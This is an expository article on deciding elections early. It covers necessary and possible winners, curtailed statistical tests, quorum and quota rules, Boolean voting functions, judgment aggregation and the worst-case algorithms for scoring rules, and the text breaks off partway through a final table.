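# Necessary winners: deciding a vote before all the ballots are in

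## What it means for a vote to be decided early

The winner of an election can be certain before all the ballots are counted. Suppose 100 people each vote for one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. After 90 ballots, A has 41 votes, B has 30 and C has 19. With the ten remaining ballots, B can reach at most 40 and C at most 29, so A has won and officials can stop counting. The last ten ballots could be cast in 3^10 = 59,049 different ways, but nobody has to check them all, because A wins even in the worst case, where all ten go to B.

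If one vote moves from A to C, the totals become 40, 30 and 20, and ten more votes for B would now produce a tie. Nobody can overtake A, but A may have to share first place or go through a tie-break.

A *voting rule* is a fixed procedure that turns a full set of ballots into one or more winners; the rule above, most votes wins, is plurality. A *partial profile* is everything the counters know about the votes so far, with some ballots missing or only partly filled in. A *completion* is one way to fill in the unknown parts without contradicting the known ones. A *necessary winner* wins in every completion, and a *possible winner* wins in at least one. Because rules can produce ties, "wins" can mean winning alone, as a *unique winner*, or being among the winners, perhaps tied, as a *co-winner*. With 41 votes, A is a necessary unique winner; with 40, A is only a necessary co-winner and B is a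 possible co-winner. An outcome is *settled* if it is the same in every completion. *Outstanding ballots* are those that will or may count but whose content nobody yet knows.

### One set of ballots, three answers

When voters rank the candidates, whether the vote is already decided depends heavily on the voting rule. *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*, a 2020 survey by Lang, gives a small example with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. Voter 1 has said only that a is their favourite. Voter 2 has said only that they prefer b to a. Voter 3 has given a full ranking, with c first, a second and b third.

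Voter 1's ranking can be completed in two ways, and voter 2's in three, since c can go above, between or below the other two candidates. Voter 3's ranking is always cab, meaning c first, a second and b third, so there are 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 completions. The table leaves out voter 3 and gives the winner of each completion under three rules. The first rule elects the Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival in turn, if there is one. The second is plurality with ties left standing, and the third is plurality with ties broken in the order b, a, c.

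| Voter 2 | Voter 1 | Condorcet winner | Plurality | Plurality, ties broken b, a, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bac | abc | a | three-way tie | b |
| bac | acb | a | three-way tie | b |
| bca | abc | none | three-way tie | b |
| bca | acb | c | three-way tie | b |
| cba | abc | c | c alone | c |
| cba | acb | c | c alone | c |

Under the Condorcet criterion, a and c are both possible winners and nobody is a necessary winner. In the third row the majorities form a cycle: a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. With the same voters and answers, c wins or shares the win in every row under plain plurality, so c is a necessary co-winner. Adding the tie-break makes c lose in four of the six rows because the order puts c last. An order that put c first would make c win in all six.

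If voter 2 also reports that a is better than c, only the first two rows remain possible. In both, a is the Condorcet winner, but b wins under plurality with the tie-break. The two rules therefore give different winners for the same partial profile, and both winners are certain without knowing how voter 1 ranks b against c. Anyone who announces that a result is settled has to name the rule, including the tie-break.

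If a rule always produces exactly one winner, questioning can stop as soon as a necessary winner exists, and not before. If the rule allows ties, Lang says that whether to stop at that point depends on the context. For example, before voter 2's extra answer, c was certain to at least tie for the plurality win, but nobody could tell whether c would win alone. Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, avoids this problem by stopping when the necessary winner is the only possible winner left.

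### Where the idea came from

Statisticians were stopping counts for this reason long before anyone studied it in elections. They call it curtailment, which means ending a test once its result cannot change. *Curtailed and Uniformly Most Powerful Sequential Tests* (Eisenberg and Ghosh, 1980) describes how to build such tests, starting from the fact that the last part of a fixed sample often cannot change the decision.

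*Multiple Category-Lot Quality Assurance Sampling* (Olives, Valadez and colleagues, 2012) describes stopping early, once the result is certain, as a fifty-year-old practice and illustrates it with surveys of a parasitic worm disease in East African schools. Examiners plan to test 15 children and classify the school as badly affected if more than seven are infected. They can stop once they have found eight infected children, or eight uninfected ones, since at most seven of the 15 can then be infected. Stopping at either point does not change the survey's error rates. In simulations of a three-category version using data from 388 schools, stopping early reduced the average number of children tested from 15 to 12.9.

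The same arithmetic applies to clinical trials. *Clinical Trial Design Using A Stopped Negative Binomial Distribution* (Deveaux, Kane and Zelterman, 2015) describes a trial of up to 17 patients that succeeds if seven respond to the treatment. The trial ends at the seventh responder or the eleventh non-responder. One of these must happen by the seventeenth patient, because six responders and ten non-responders make only 16 patients.

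*How Many Posterior Samples?* (Corlay and Enttsel, 2026) states the principle in general form. Its "voters" are randomly generated reconstructions of an image, and each vote is the label that a classifier gives to one of them. The count stops as soon as the decision would be the same however the remaining samples voted, so stopping early always gives the same decision as the full count. If a label needs 28 votes out of 32, the count ends at the twenty-eighth vote in favour or the fifth against, since five votes against leave at most 27 in favour. In the experiment with the largest saving, the rule cut the average number of generated samples per image from 406 to 154 and changed no verdict.

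*A stochastically curtailed two-arm randomised phase II trial design for binary outcomes* (Law, Grayling and Mander, 2020) distinguishes non-stochastic curtailment, which stops a trial once the final decision is certain, from stochastic curtailment, which stops it once the decision is very likely. Only non-stochastic curtailment corresponds to a necessary winner, because a trial that stops when the decision is 99 per cent likely will occasionally give a different verdict from the one the full sample would have given.

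The question reached voting theory through computer science. In *Vote Elicitation* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm asked when someone questioning voters one after another can stop. They wanted to avoid unnecessary questions because working out and communicating preferences can take effort, and because voters may want to keep private any preferences that aren't needed to determine the outcome. Given the known votes, a number of unknown votes and a candidate h, they asked whether the unknown votes could be cast so that h does not win. If no such votes are possible, h is a necessary winner. Konczak and Lang introduced that term three years later in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, which defined necessary and possible winners and applied both ideas to incomplete ballots as well as ballots not yet cast. Xia and Conitzer (2011) write in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners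 under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* that deciding whether questioning may end with a declared winner "is exactly the necessary winner problem".

The definitions have a consequence that makes early stopping safe. New information can remove completions but never add any. A necessary winner therefore stays one as more votes come in, and a candidate who has dropped out of the possible winners never comes back. (Readers who check this in Konczak and Lang will find the statement about necessary winners printed the wrong way round.)

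### What can be missing

On election night, the missing information is usually whole ballots, but rankings can also be partly known. An organiser may have asked everybody for only their first two choices, leaving the lower places of each ranking blank. Or a voter may have given only scattered comparisons, such as b above a and d above c. Scattered comparisons are the most general case, since a missing ballot is a ballot with no comparisons on it. If a voter puts a above b and b above c, every completion of that ballot must also put a above c.

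Two ballots can look identical but carry different information. Lang distinguishes truncated ballots, on which every unlisted candidate ranks below the listed ones, from incomplete lists, on which voters rank only the candidates they know and the others could go anywhere. Suppose three of five voters write only "a". If these are truncated ballots, a has three of the five first places and has won under plurality. If they are incomplete lists, any candidate can still win, because all three voters might rank an unlisted candidate first.

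A voter may also leave part of a ballot blank on purpose. Konczak and Lang distinguish a voter whose full preference exists but has not reached the counters from a voter who refuses to compare some of the candidates. Completions suit the first kind of voter. Where the election rules let people leave lower places empty, a ballot with two names on it is finished, and a test that fills in the rest adds rankings the voter did not give.

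Sometimes a whole candidate is missing, because someone enters after the voters have ranked everyone else. Lang gives an example with twelve voters, whose first choices are split 5, 4 and 3 between a, b and c, under plurality with ties broken alphabetically. Then y enters. Candidate a can still win, for instance if nobody puts y first. If two of a's supporters prefer y, the totals for a, b, c and y become 3, 4, 3 and 2, and b wins. Candidate c cannot win, because a and b would both have to fall below three votes. That would take five voters switching to y, who would then win.

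### What the guarantee rests on

A guarantee of victory covers only the completions that someone has allowed for, and it fails if the actual completion is not among them. In the earlier count of 41, 30 and 19, A leads B by 11 votes with ten ballots outstanding, so A is certain to win. But if an eleventh ballot turns up in a forgotten mail bag and all eleven name B, A and B tie at 41, and a tie-break may give B the election.

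So the list of voters has to be fixed. Lang writes that when it is open, all-or-nothing notions stop making sense, and one has to ask instead who is likely enough to win. If officials can vouch for an upper limit on the number of ballots still to come, a less drastic remedy is to treat as outstanding every ballot that may count. With up to twelve still to come, A would need a lead of 13 to be sure of winning alone.

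Votes must also be final once cast. If one of A's 41 supporters withdraws, A drops to 40 and B can tie. If that supporter switches to B instead, the margin changes by two votes rather than one, so B can reach 41 and win. In an online poll that lets everybody edit their answers until it closes, the result isn't decided before then, however large the lead.

Void ballots need a rule as well. A void ballot among the last ten cannot hurt A, because it adds nothing to B. A void ballot found among A's 41 in a recount has the same effect as a withdrawal. If the election is valid only with 95 good ballots, six void ones among the last ten would annul it despite A's lead.

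The treatment of ties is the assumption that readers of the research literature most often have to look up, because a theorem proved under one convention may not hold under another. Both of Walsh's papers assume an odd number of voters to keep ties rare. The 2007 survey breaks any remaining ties at random, while Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, has a chair break them in the unfavourable direction. Xia and Conitzer treat unique winners and co-winners as separate problems.

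### How hard the test can be

Checking A's lead took one comparison per rival, but checking can be harder when voters rank the candidates. There are 120 ways to rank five candidates, so ten missing ballots can be filled in 120^10 ways, about 6 × 10^20, which is too many for a computer to check one at a time. Whether there is a faster method depends on the voting rule, and computer scientists have standard terms for how hard the problem is under each rule.

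*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The plurality check is in *P*.

*NP* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether c is a possible winner is in NP if the voting rule is quick to apply, because a single completion in which c wins is such a proof.

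*coNP* is the class of problems whose "no" answers have a short proof. Deciding whether c is a necessary winner is in coNP, because one completion of the ballots in which c loses proves that the answer is "no". Walsh applies the same argument to deciding whether to stop questioning voters, since two completions with different winners prove that it is too early to stop.

The hardest problems in these two classes are called *NP-complete* and *coNP-complete*, and no polynomial-time method is known for any of them. For the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and passes on that candidate's ballots, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a candidate can still fail to win is NP-complete even with one ballot missing. The difficulty can also depend on whether whole ballots or only some comparisons between candidates are missing. For a knockout contest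 of pairwise majority votes, where some votes count more than others, Walsh found a polynomial-time test for missing whole ballots but proved the problem coNP-complete for missing comparisons with four or more candidates.

Because the problem is in coNP, one counterexample is enough to refute a false claim that counting may stop. But a true claim may have no short proof, and anyone checking it then has to rely on how thorough the search was for a way the candidate could lose.

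If every completion has some chance of occurring, a necessary winner is a candidate whose probability of winning is 1. Under plurality, a few comparisons are enough to recognise one, but computing a candidate's probability of winning can be much harder. Xia and Conitzer report a 2008 result that computing it from separate odds for each voter's ballot is #P-hard under plurality when the number of candidates has no limit. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem in *#P*, the class of problems that involve counting short proofs, such as the completions in which c wins.

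## Yes-or-no votes: majorities, quotas, weights and logical formulas

Suppose a motion passes if at least k of n voters say yes, and everybody has to vote yes or no. The motion has passed once k people have voted yes. It has failed once n − k + 1 people have voted no, because there can then be at most k − 1 yes votes.

For nine judges who decide by majority, k is 5, and five votes on either side settle the case. If the judges need six votes to overturn an earlier ruling, six yes votes settle the matter one way and four no votes settle it the other way. Counting can then stop after four votes at the earliest, if all four are no. It may have to go on to the ninth, since five yes votes and three no votes leave the decision to the last judge. (The average number lies in between and depends on how likely each judge is to vote yes.)

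Any six yes votes, or any four no votes, are a *certificate* here, meaning a set of known votes that settles the outcome by itself. Anyone checking an announcement needs to see only those votes. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2018) writes a partial profile as a row of 1s, 0s and stars, with a star for each missing vote. The row is a certificate if the outcome is the same whatever 1s and 0s replace the stars.

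### Weighted votes

Shareholders usually have one vote per share, so the test adds up weights instead of counting people. Let Y be the total weight of the yes votes so far, U the weight still outstanding and q the quota. The outcome is certain to be yes when Y ≥ q, and no when Y + U < q. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, calls such a rule a threshold function. The rule for the nine judges is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

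Five shareholders hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes, and a motion needs more than half of the 100 to pass. If the holders of 40 and 15 say yes, the motion has passed with 55 votes, even though the other three have not voted. If instead the holders of 25 and 15 and one of the holders of 10 say yes, three people are in favour but the motion has only 50 votes, and it fails if the other two vote no.

With a higher quota, fewer votes against a motion are enough to guarantee its defeat. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a special resolution needs 75 per cent. With that quota, the holder of 40 votes can defeat the motion alone, because the other four have only 60 votes between them.

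### A majority of what?

In the cases so far, everyone had to vote. When people can abstain or stay away, "a majority" can mean a majority of all members or a majority of the votes cast, and the result can be settled under one definition while still open under the other.

Imagine a body of 90 members in which 42 have voted yes, 20 have voted no, 12 have abstained and 16 have not yet voted. If the motion needs a majority of all members, which is 46, it still needs four more yes votes and may not get them. If it needs only a majority of the votes cast, it is already certain to pass, because at most 36 members can vote no. Let Y, N and U be the numbers of yes, no and outstanding votes. A motion that needs a majority of the votes cast is certain to pass when Y > N + U and, if a tie defeats it, certain to fail when N ≥ Y + U.

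The same British statute uses both bases. A written ordinary resolution needs a majority of the total voting rights of all eligible members, but a show of hands at a meeting needs only a majority of the votes cast. Someone who applied the rule for meetings to a written resolution could announce the result too soon.

Terzopoulou (2020), in *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments*, collects further examples. The United Nations Security Council needs yes votes from nine of its fifteen members to decide a procedural matter. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a no, and any seven members who abstain or vote no defeat the proposal. When the Council of the European Union decides by unanimity, an abstention has the same effect as a yes. A single no defeats the proposal, which is certain to pass only once every member has voted yes or abstained.

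A motion has a two-thirds majority of the votes cast if the yes votes are at least double the no votes, as explained in the *Frequently Asked Questions* on Robert's Rules, a widely used American manual for meetings. Against 34 no votes, a motion needs 68 in favour. Such a motion has already passed if Y ≥ 2(N + U), since it then has the required majority even if every outstanding vote is a no.

### When staying away is worse than voting no

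A quorum is a minimum number of participants without which a vote is invalid. It can make the obvious worst case the wrong one.

Suppose a motion put to 90 members passes if it gets more yes than no votes and at least 50 members vote. So far 46 have voted yes and the other 44 have not voted. The motion will pass by 46 to 44 if the remaining members all vote no, but it will fail if they all stay away, because only 46 members will have voted. Checking only the case where everyone else votes no is therefore not enough to show that the motion is certain to pass.

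The correct test has two conditions, each with its own worst case. The yes side must stay ahead if all the outstanding members vote no, so Y > N + U. The quorum must also be met if nobody else votes, so Y + N ≥ 50. The motion passes in every completion if both conditions hold, but fails in the corresponding worst case if either does not. To check whether the motion has already failed, it is enough to test the case where every outstanding member votes yes, because more yes votes help with both the majority and the quorum.

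In the example, any four more votes guarantee that the motion passes. If four opponents vote no, the count is 46 to 4, the quorum is met, and the remaining 40 members can no longer stop the motion. The opponents would have had a better chance of defeating it by not voting, because their votes counted towards the quorum.

Terzopoulou gives a similar case, in which a college board of 100 decides whether to offer fresh fruit on campus. At least 21 members must express a judgment, and at least half of those must be in favour. Twenty members want the fruit, and the only other person with an opinion is the president, who opposes it. If she votes no, she completes the quorum and the proposal passes by 20 to 1, whereas it fails if she abstains.

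Terzopoulou also works out when a rule avoids this problem. If each additional vote cast leaves the required number of yes votes unchanged or raises it by one, then the worst case for yes is that everyone else votes no. A majority of the votes cast meets this condition. A majority with a quorum of 50 does not, because no number of yes votes is enough when 49 votes are cast, but 26 are enough when 50 are cast. The paper equates the condition with having a fixed threshold, either for the yes votes or for their lead over the no votes. That is too strict, since a requirement of two thirds of the votes cast also meets the condition.

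### Who may stop early

Even if a result is mathematically settled, the rules of an organisation may not allow it to act on the result. Aragon makes software for organisations whose members vote on a blockchain with tokens. Aragon's *Token Voting* documentation describes an "early execution" mode, in which a proposal can take effect before the voting period ends if it would pass even with all the remaining votes against it. The software computes

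worst-case support = yes votes / (total votes − abstentions)

and requires this to be above the support threshold. The denominator includes all the outstanding votes, so the formula treats them as no votes.

The software tests participation separately and counts only votes already cast. According to Aragon's *TokenVoting API*, support has to exceed its threshold, while participation only has to reach its minimum. With the 46 yes votes out of 90 and a support threshold of one half, the proposal passes the support test at about 51 per cent. It fails the participation test because 46 is below 50, so it has to wait. Aragon's rule counts abstentions towards participation, so four of them would be enough to let the proposal pass.

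Yield Basis, a blockchain project whose members vote with locked tokens, allows early execution, with a support threshold of 55 per cent and a minimum participation of 30 per cent. The participation test can never delay an early result here. If yes votes exceed 55 per cent of the total voting power minus abstentions, then yes votes and abstentions together exceed 55 per cent of the total, which is above the 30 per cent minimum. The problem with the 90 members arises only because their 56 per cent quorum is higher than the 50 per cent needed for support.

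Any early result assumes that the total number of votes is fixed and that votes already cast won't change. Aragon's software fixes the total by taking a snapshot of token holdings just before the proposal. It also doesn't let an organisation combine early execution with letting voters change their votes until the end. By default, the standard voting code from OpenZeppelin, another supplier of blockchain software, lets a proposal take effect only after the deadline, however large its lead.

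Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, a written resolution passes as soon as the required majority of eligible members have agreed to it, and a member who has agreed cannot withdraw. The official notes, *Agreeing to written resolutions*, explain that this lets the company know for certain when it has reached the majority. The Act has no matching rule for refusals, so a member who refuses may still agree later, until the resolution lapses, by default after 28 days. A written resolution can therefore pass on the first day, but its defeat is not certain until the period ends, even if most members have said they oppose it.

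In the US House of Representatives, a majority on the display board does not end a vote. The House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* sets a minimum of 15 minutes for most recorded votes by electronic device. If all 435 members vote, 218 yes votes are enough to pass a bill. But members can change their votes until the chair announces the result, according to the guide to House practice from the GPO, the government's publishing office.

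### Rules that need only two checks

A voting rule for yes-or-no questions is a *Boolean function*, which takes a list of yes-or-no votes and returns yes or no. If everybody votes, all the rules above are *monotone*, meaning that changing a vote from no to yes never changes the outcome from yes to no.

For a monotone function, two evaluations are enough to tell whether the outcome is settled. The first counts every missing vote as no, and the second counts every missing vote as yes. If both results are yes, the outcome is settled at yes, because any other way of filling in the missing votes includes at least the yes votes in the first evaluation. If both are no, the outcome is settled at no, because no way of filling them in adds yes votes beyond those in the second. If the results differ, the outcome is still open, because the missing votes could produce either one.

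Ünlüyurt's example is the function (x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃). One can think of x₂ as a chair who needs the support of at least one of two deputies. If both deputies have voted no, the motion fails whatever the chair does. If only one deputy has voted, and voted yes, the outcome is still open, because the motion fails if the other two vote no and passes if they vote yes.

The method also works when a yes from some voters can only hurt the motion, as long as we know which voters they are. For those voters, we swap yes and no in both evaluations.

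### Rules that depend only on the number of yes votes

Some rules are not monotone but are still easy to test. A function is *symmetric* if the outcome depends only on how many people vote yes. Suppose a panel of nine sends a case to a second hearing whenever it is closely divided, with four or five members voting yes. An extra yes vote can either trigger or prevent a second hearing.

Testing only the two cases where the missing votes are all no or all yes gives the wrong answer here. Before anyone has voted, those cases have zero and nine yes votes. Neither leads to a second hearing, so the results agree even though the outcome is still open.

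After a yes votes and b no votes, the outstanding votes can bring the final number of yes votes to any number from a to n − b, and to no other. Cicalese, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Competitive Boolean Function Evaluation*, prove that the outcome is therefore settled exactly when the function gives the same answer for every number in that range, including those between the two ends. There are at most n + 1 numbers to check, so the test is quick.

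On the panel of nine, six votes on the same side rule out a second hearing. With one vote to come, a second hearing is certain only if the panel has split 4–4, because the range of possible totals has then shrunk to four and five.

The extreme case is parity, where the outcome is yes if the number of yes votes is odd. Changing any one vote reverses the outcome, so it cannot be known until every vote is in.

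### Arbitrary formulas

A voting rule could be any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". For example, a proposal might need A's approval if x says yes and B's approval if x says no. For arbitrary formulas of this kind, deciding whether the outcome is settled is coNP-complete.

The problem is in coNP for the same reason as before, because two completions with different outcomes refute a claim that the vote is settled. To show that it is as hard as any problem in coNP, we can use the tautology problem, which is coNP-complete. A *tautology* is a formula that is true whatever values its variables take, and the problem is to decide whether a given formula F is one.

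Suppose a vote has one voter for each variable in F and one additional voter, z. Nobody has voted yet, and the motion passes if "F or z" is true. If F is a tautology, the motion passes however everyone votes, so the outcome is settled. Otherwise, some combination of the other votes makes F false, and z's vote then decides whether the motion passes, so the outcome is open. A fast test for settled outcomes would therefore also be a fast test for tautologies.

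The voter z lets the test distinguish a tautology from a formula F that is false in every completion. Without z, the vote would be settled in both cases.

The difficulty comes from the number of missing votes, not the length of the formula. With ten votes missing, a computer can try all 1,024 completions, but with 40 missing there are about a trillion. Certificates are also harder to recognise. Under a quota, counting is enough to check whether a set of votes is a certificate, but under an arbitrary formula, that check is itself the coNP-complete problem.

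### Calculating with "unknown"

It takes less computation to treat "unknown" as a third value and calculate with it. The rules depend on whether the missing vote could change the result. Whatever the other vote is, a no makes "x and y" false and a yes makes "x or y" true.

| x | y | x and y | x or y |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | unknown | unknown | yes |
| no | unknown | no | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

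The negation of an unknown value is unknown. Evaluating the formula from the inside out takes a single pass. If the final value is yes or no, the outcome is settled, because each step gives a definite answer only when the missing votes cannot change it.

The outcome may still be settled, however, when the final value is "unknown". The simplest case is "x or not x". Both parts are unknown, so the method returns "unknown", although the formula is true whether x is true or false. The same happens with the proposal that needs A's approval or B's, depending on x, which can be written as (x and A) or (not x and B). If A and B have both approved, the proposal passes either way, but the calculation gives "unknown or unknown".

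Deshpande and colleagues treat a formula that is always true, such as "x or not x", as settled before anybody votes, so the best strategy is to answer "true" and ask nobody. They contrast this with earlier work that also requires an explanation, namely one part of the formula that the known votes make true. Under that stricter standard, somebody has to ask x, even though the answer can't change the outcome.

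The three-valued method is exact if each variable occurs only once in the formula. Ünlüyurt calls such functions *read-once* and gives the example x₁ or (x₂ and (x₃ or x₄)). If x₁, x₃ and x₄ have voted no and x₂ is missing, the inner bracket is no, so the outer bracket and the whole formula are also no.

To see why the method is exact here, suppose "G and H" evaluates to unknown, where G and H share no variables and the method is already exact for each of them. Neither part is no, and at least one is unknown. Some completion therefore makes G true and some completion makes H true, and both can happen together because G and H involve different voters. The unknown part can also turn out false, which makes the whole formula false, so the outcome is open. The same argument works for "or", with yes and no exchanged. It fails for "x or not x" because making both parts false would require x to vote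 both no and yes.

The method is also exact for formulas without "not", even if variables occur many times. If such a formula's final value is "unknown", the result is yes when all the missing votes are yes and no when they are all no. The method can therefore miss a settled outcome only if the formula contains "not" and some missing vote occurs more than once.

### Linked questions

Logical formulas arise when a group has to answer several connected questions. For example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if the contract was valid (p) and the defendant broke it (q), so the conclusion is "p and q". Judge 1 accepts p but not q, judge 2 accepts q but not p, and judge 3 has not yet answered.

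If the judges vote on the conclusion, the case is already settled, because judges 1 and 2 both reject "p and q" and two of three votes are a majority. If the judges vote on p and q separately and then derive the conclusion, the case is still open, because each question is tied one to one and judge 3 decides both.

| Judge 3 on p | Judge 3 on q | Majority on p | Majority on q | Conclusion derived from p and q | Vote on the conclusion |
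|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | no | no | no |

*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) calls the two procedures conclusion-based and premise-based. They give different results in the first row, because majorities accept p and accept q, but a majority rejects "p and q". This is the doctrinal paradox, which *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes as a classical example of rational individual judgments leading to an irrational collective one. The paradox is a starting point of *judgment aggregation*, the study of how groups can combine answers to logically connected questions.

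A clerk who has only the first two judges' answers can therefore close the case under one procedure but not the other. Under the premise-based procedure, part of judge 3's answer may be enough. If judge 3 rejects p, the conclusion is no, whatever judge 3 thinks about q.

The test is easy for "p and q" because the conclusion contains no "not", so two evaluations are enough. For more complicated conclusions, the test can be hard even when only one judge's answers are missing. In *Computational Aspects of Manipulation and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a third judge can force a particular conclusion under the premise-based procedure when the other two judges' answers are known.

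In their proof, judge 1 accepts and judge 2 rejects every premise except one extra premise, which both reject. The third judge therefore decides the other premises. The conclusion is "the extra premise or F", where F is a formula built from those other premises, so the group can accept it only if the third judge's answers make F true. Deciding whether any answers do so is a well-known NP-complete problem. The question is the same for an honest judge whose answers have not arrived, so deciding whether the conclusion can still be yes is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is settled at no is coNP-complete.

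### Blank answers

Most of Terzopoulou's results on incomplete judgments concern people who have no opinion on a question, rather than people whose answers are missing. Terzopoulou shows that letting people skip questions makes contradictions like the doctrinal paradox more common under simple majority, where a statement wins if more people accept it than reject it.

For any set of linked questions, it is easy to construct a case where the group contradicts itself although no member does. If one person accepts p and accepts q, another rejects "p and q", and everybody else leaves all three questions blank, the group accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q".

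Blank answers can make a group's decisions inconsistent even with only two statements. Suppose three people vote on "build the school north of the river" and "build the school south of the river", and only one school is possible. If all three answer both questions consistently, majorities cannot accept both statements, because any two majorities of three people share at least one person, who would have to say yes to both. Now suppose persons 1 and 3 say yes to north and leave south blank, while person 2 says no to north and yes to south. North wins by 2 to 1 and south wins by 1 to 0, so the group accepts both statements. This is Terzopoulou's smallest example, with the school added.

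If the blanks are answers that have not yet arrived, the result for south is certain to be no, rather than the yes it gets if the blanks are abstentions. Persons 1 and 3 have not answered on south, but they have said yes to north, so the only consistent way to complete their answers is with a no to south. South then loses by two votes to one.

Terzopoulou describes a rule for an odd number of people that always answers both questions and never contradicts itself. If everyone answers both questions, the majority decides each one. If even one person leaves a question blank, the group answers yes to the first and no to the second, however the others vote.

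## Several candidates: finding the worst case for the leader

In a yes-or-no vote under a monotone rule, the worst case for "yes" is that every missing vote is a no. With several candidates, the leader's worst case is different for each rival. If ten ballots are outstanding under plurality, each rival does best if all ten name that rival.

We can test the rivals one at a time and give each its own worst case. Candidate c is not certain to win alone if even one rival w does at least as well as c in even one completion. It doesn't matter how the other candidates do in that completion, or even whether w wins it, because c has not won alone either way. If no rival can tie with c or finish ahead of c, then c is a necessary unique winner. If some can tie but none can finish ahead, c is a necessary co-winner.

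To win under a fixed tie-break order, c must finish ahead of the rivals who come before c in the order and at least level with the rest.

A second simplification, for rules that add up points, is to consider each ballot separately. The lead of c over w is the sum of c's leads on the individual ballots, and each voter fills in a ballot independently of the others, so the smallest possible total lead is the sum of the smallest possible leads on each ballot. For five candidates and ten missing ballots, this takes only 40 small calculations, one for each pairing of a ballot with a rival.

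If c fails the test, the calculation also produces a completion in which w catches up. Anyone who disputes the officials' claim can show them that completion.

### When whole ballots are missing

Let S(c) and S(w) be the points of c and w so far, and let u be the number of outstanding ballots. Under plurality, the worst ballot for c against w puts w first and adds one point to w's total. So c is a necessary co-winner if, for every rival w,

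S(c) ≥ S(w) + u

and a necessary unique winner if the left side is always strictly greater. Since u is the same for every rival, only the runner-up needs checking.

The *Borda rule* gives m − 1 points for first place among m candidates, m − 2 for second place, and so on down to 0 for last. The worst ballot puts w first and c last, which changes the gap by m − 1 points. The test becomes

S(c) ≥ S(w) + u(m − 1)

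again with strict inequality for a unique winner. Suppose there are five candidates and c leads the runner-up by 14 points. Three missing ballots can take back at most 12 points, so c has won. Four could take back 16. With ten candidates, the same lead of 14 would not be safe against even two missing ballots, which could take back 18.

Plurality and Borda are both positional scoring rules, which give s₁ points for first place, s₂ for second, and so on down to sₘ for last, never more for a lower place than for a higher one. Under any such rule, a missing ballot can change the gap between two candidates by at most s₁ − sₘ.

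| Rule | Points on each ballot | Largest change in the gap per missing ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 for first place | 1 |
| k-approval | 1 for each of the top k places | 1 |
| Veto | 1 for every place except the last | 1 |
| Borda | m − 1 for first place, down to 0 for last | m − 1 |

If some voters count for more than others, u is the total weight still outstanding.

### When rankings are partly filled in

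Once voters have given part of their rankings, the runner-up may no longer be the leader's most dangerous rival. Suppose ten voters in a plurality election have not revealed their first choice, but have all ranked the runner-up below somebody else. The runner-up cannot gain any of those ten votes, but a candidate much further behind might gain them all.

Xia and Conitzer give an algorithm that handles any mixture of known and unknown comparisons. It looks at one rival w at a time and, for each ballot, uses two sets of candidates:

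- Up(w) contains w and every candidate whom the voter has put above w.
- Down(c) contains c and every candidate whom the voter has put below c.

Both sets include comparisons that follow from others. What happens next depends on whether the voter has put c above w.

If the voter has not, the two sets have no candidate in common. A shared candidate would be below c and above w (or be one of the two), and then c would have to be above w. So we can put all of Up(w) at the top of the ballot, with w last among them, and all of Down(c) at the bottom, with c first among them. Everyone else goes in between. This gives w the highest place that w can ever have on this ballot, which is number |Up(w)|, and gives c the lowest, which is number m + 1 − |Down(c)|. (The bars stand for the number of candidates in a set.)

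If the voter has put c above w, that order is fixed, and the best result for w is to lose by as little as possible. The candidates in both sets form a *block*, with c at the top, w at the bottom, and the rest fixed between them. All other candidates should go outside the block, because taking one out from between c and w moves c down a place or w up a place, and neither can help c.

The block can then move up and down the ranking, as long as it stays below the candidates in Up(w) who are not in Down(c) and above the candidates in Down(c) who are not in Up(w). The algorithm tries every position in that range and keeps the one where c gains the fewest points on w.

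For example, a voter ranking six candidates, c, w, x, y, z and v, has put c above x, x above w, y above w, and c above z, and has revealed nothing about v. Up(w) contains c, x, y and w, and Down(c) contains c, x, w and z. The block consists of the candidates in both sets, which are c, x and w. Candidate y goes above the block and z goes below it, but v can go on either side, so the block has two possible positions.

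| Order on the ballot | c's lead under Borda | c's lead under 2-approval | c's lead under 4-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| y, c, x, w, z, v | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y, v, c, x, w, z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Under Borda, only the block's length matters, not its position, because each place is worth one point more than the one below it. Under 2-approval, the block should move down until c also misses the top two. Under 4-approval, it should stay up, where w also gets a point.

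After treating every ballot in this way, the algorithm adds up the points. If w has at least as many as c, then c is not a necessary unique winner and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it goes on to the next rival. If no rival matches or beats c in its own test, c is certain to win alone. The test for a necessary co-winner is the same, except that w must have strictly more points than c to rule c out.

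### Why c and w need a joint worst case

Skipping the block and calculating the leader's lowest possible total and the rival's highest possible total separately can give the wrong answer, as an example with seven voters and four candidates shows. The leader is a, and the rule is 2-approval, so each voter gives one point to each of their top two candidates.

- Four voters rank a and b in the top two.
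- One voter ranks a and c in the top two.
- Two voters have said only that they prefer a to b.

On the five known ballots, a has 5 points, b has 4 and c has 1. On each of the other two ballots, a could come third, with only b below, and get nothing, so a's lowest total is 5. On the same ballots, b could instead come second, behind a, and get a point each time, so b's highest total is 6. Judging by these two totals, b can overtake a.

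But b cannot reach 6 while a stays at 5. These are all the ways in which a voter who prefers a to b can place the two:

| Places of a and b | Points for a | Points for b |
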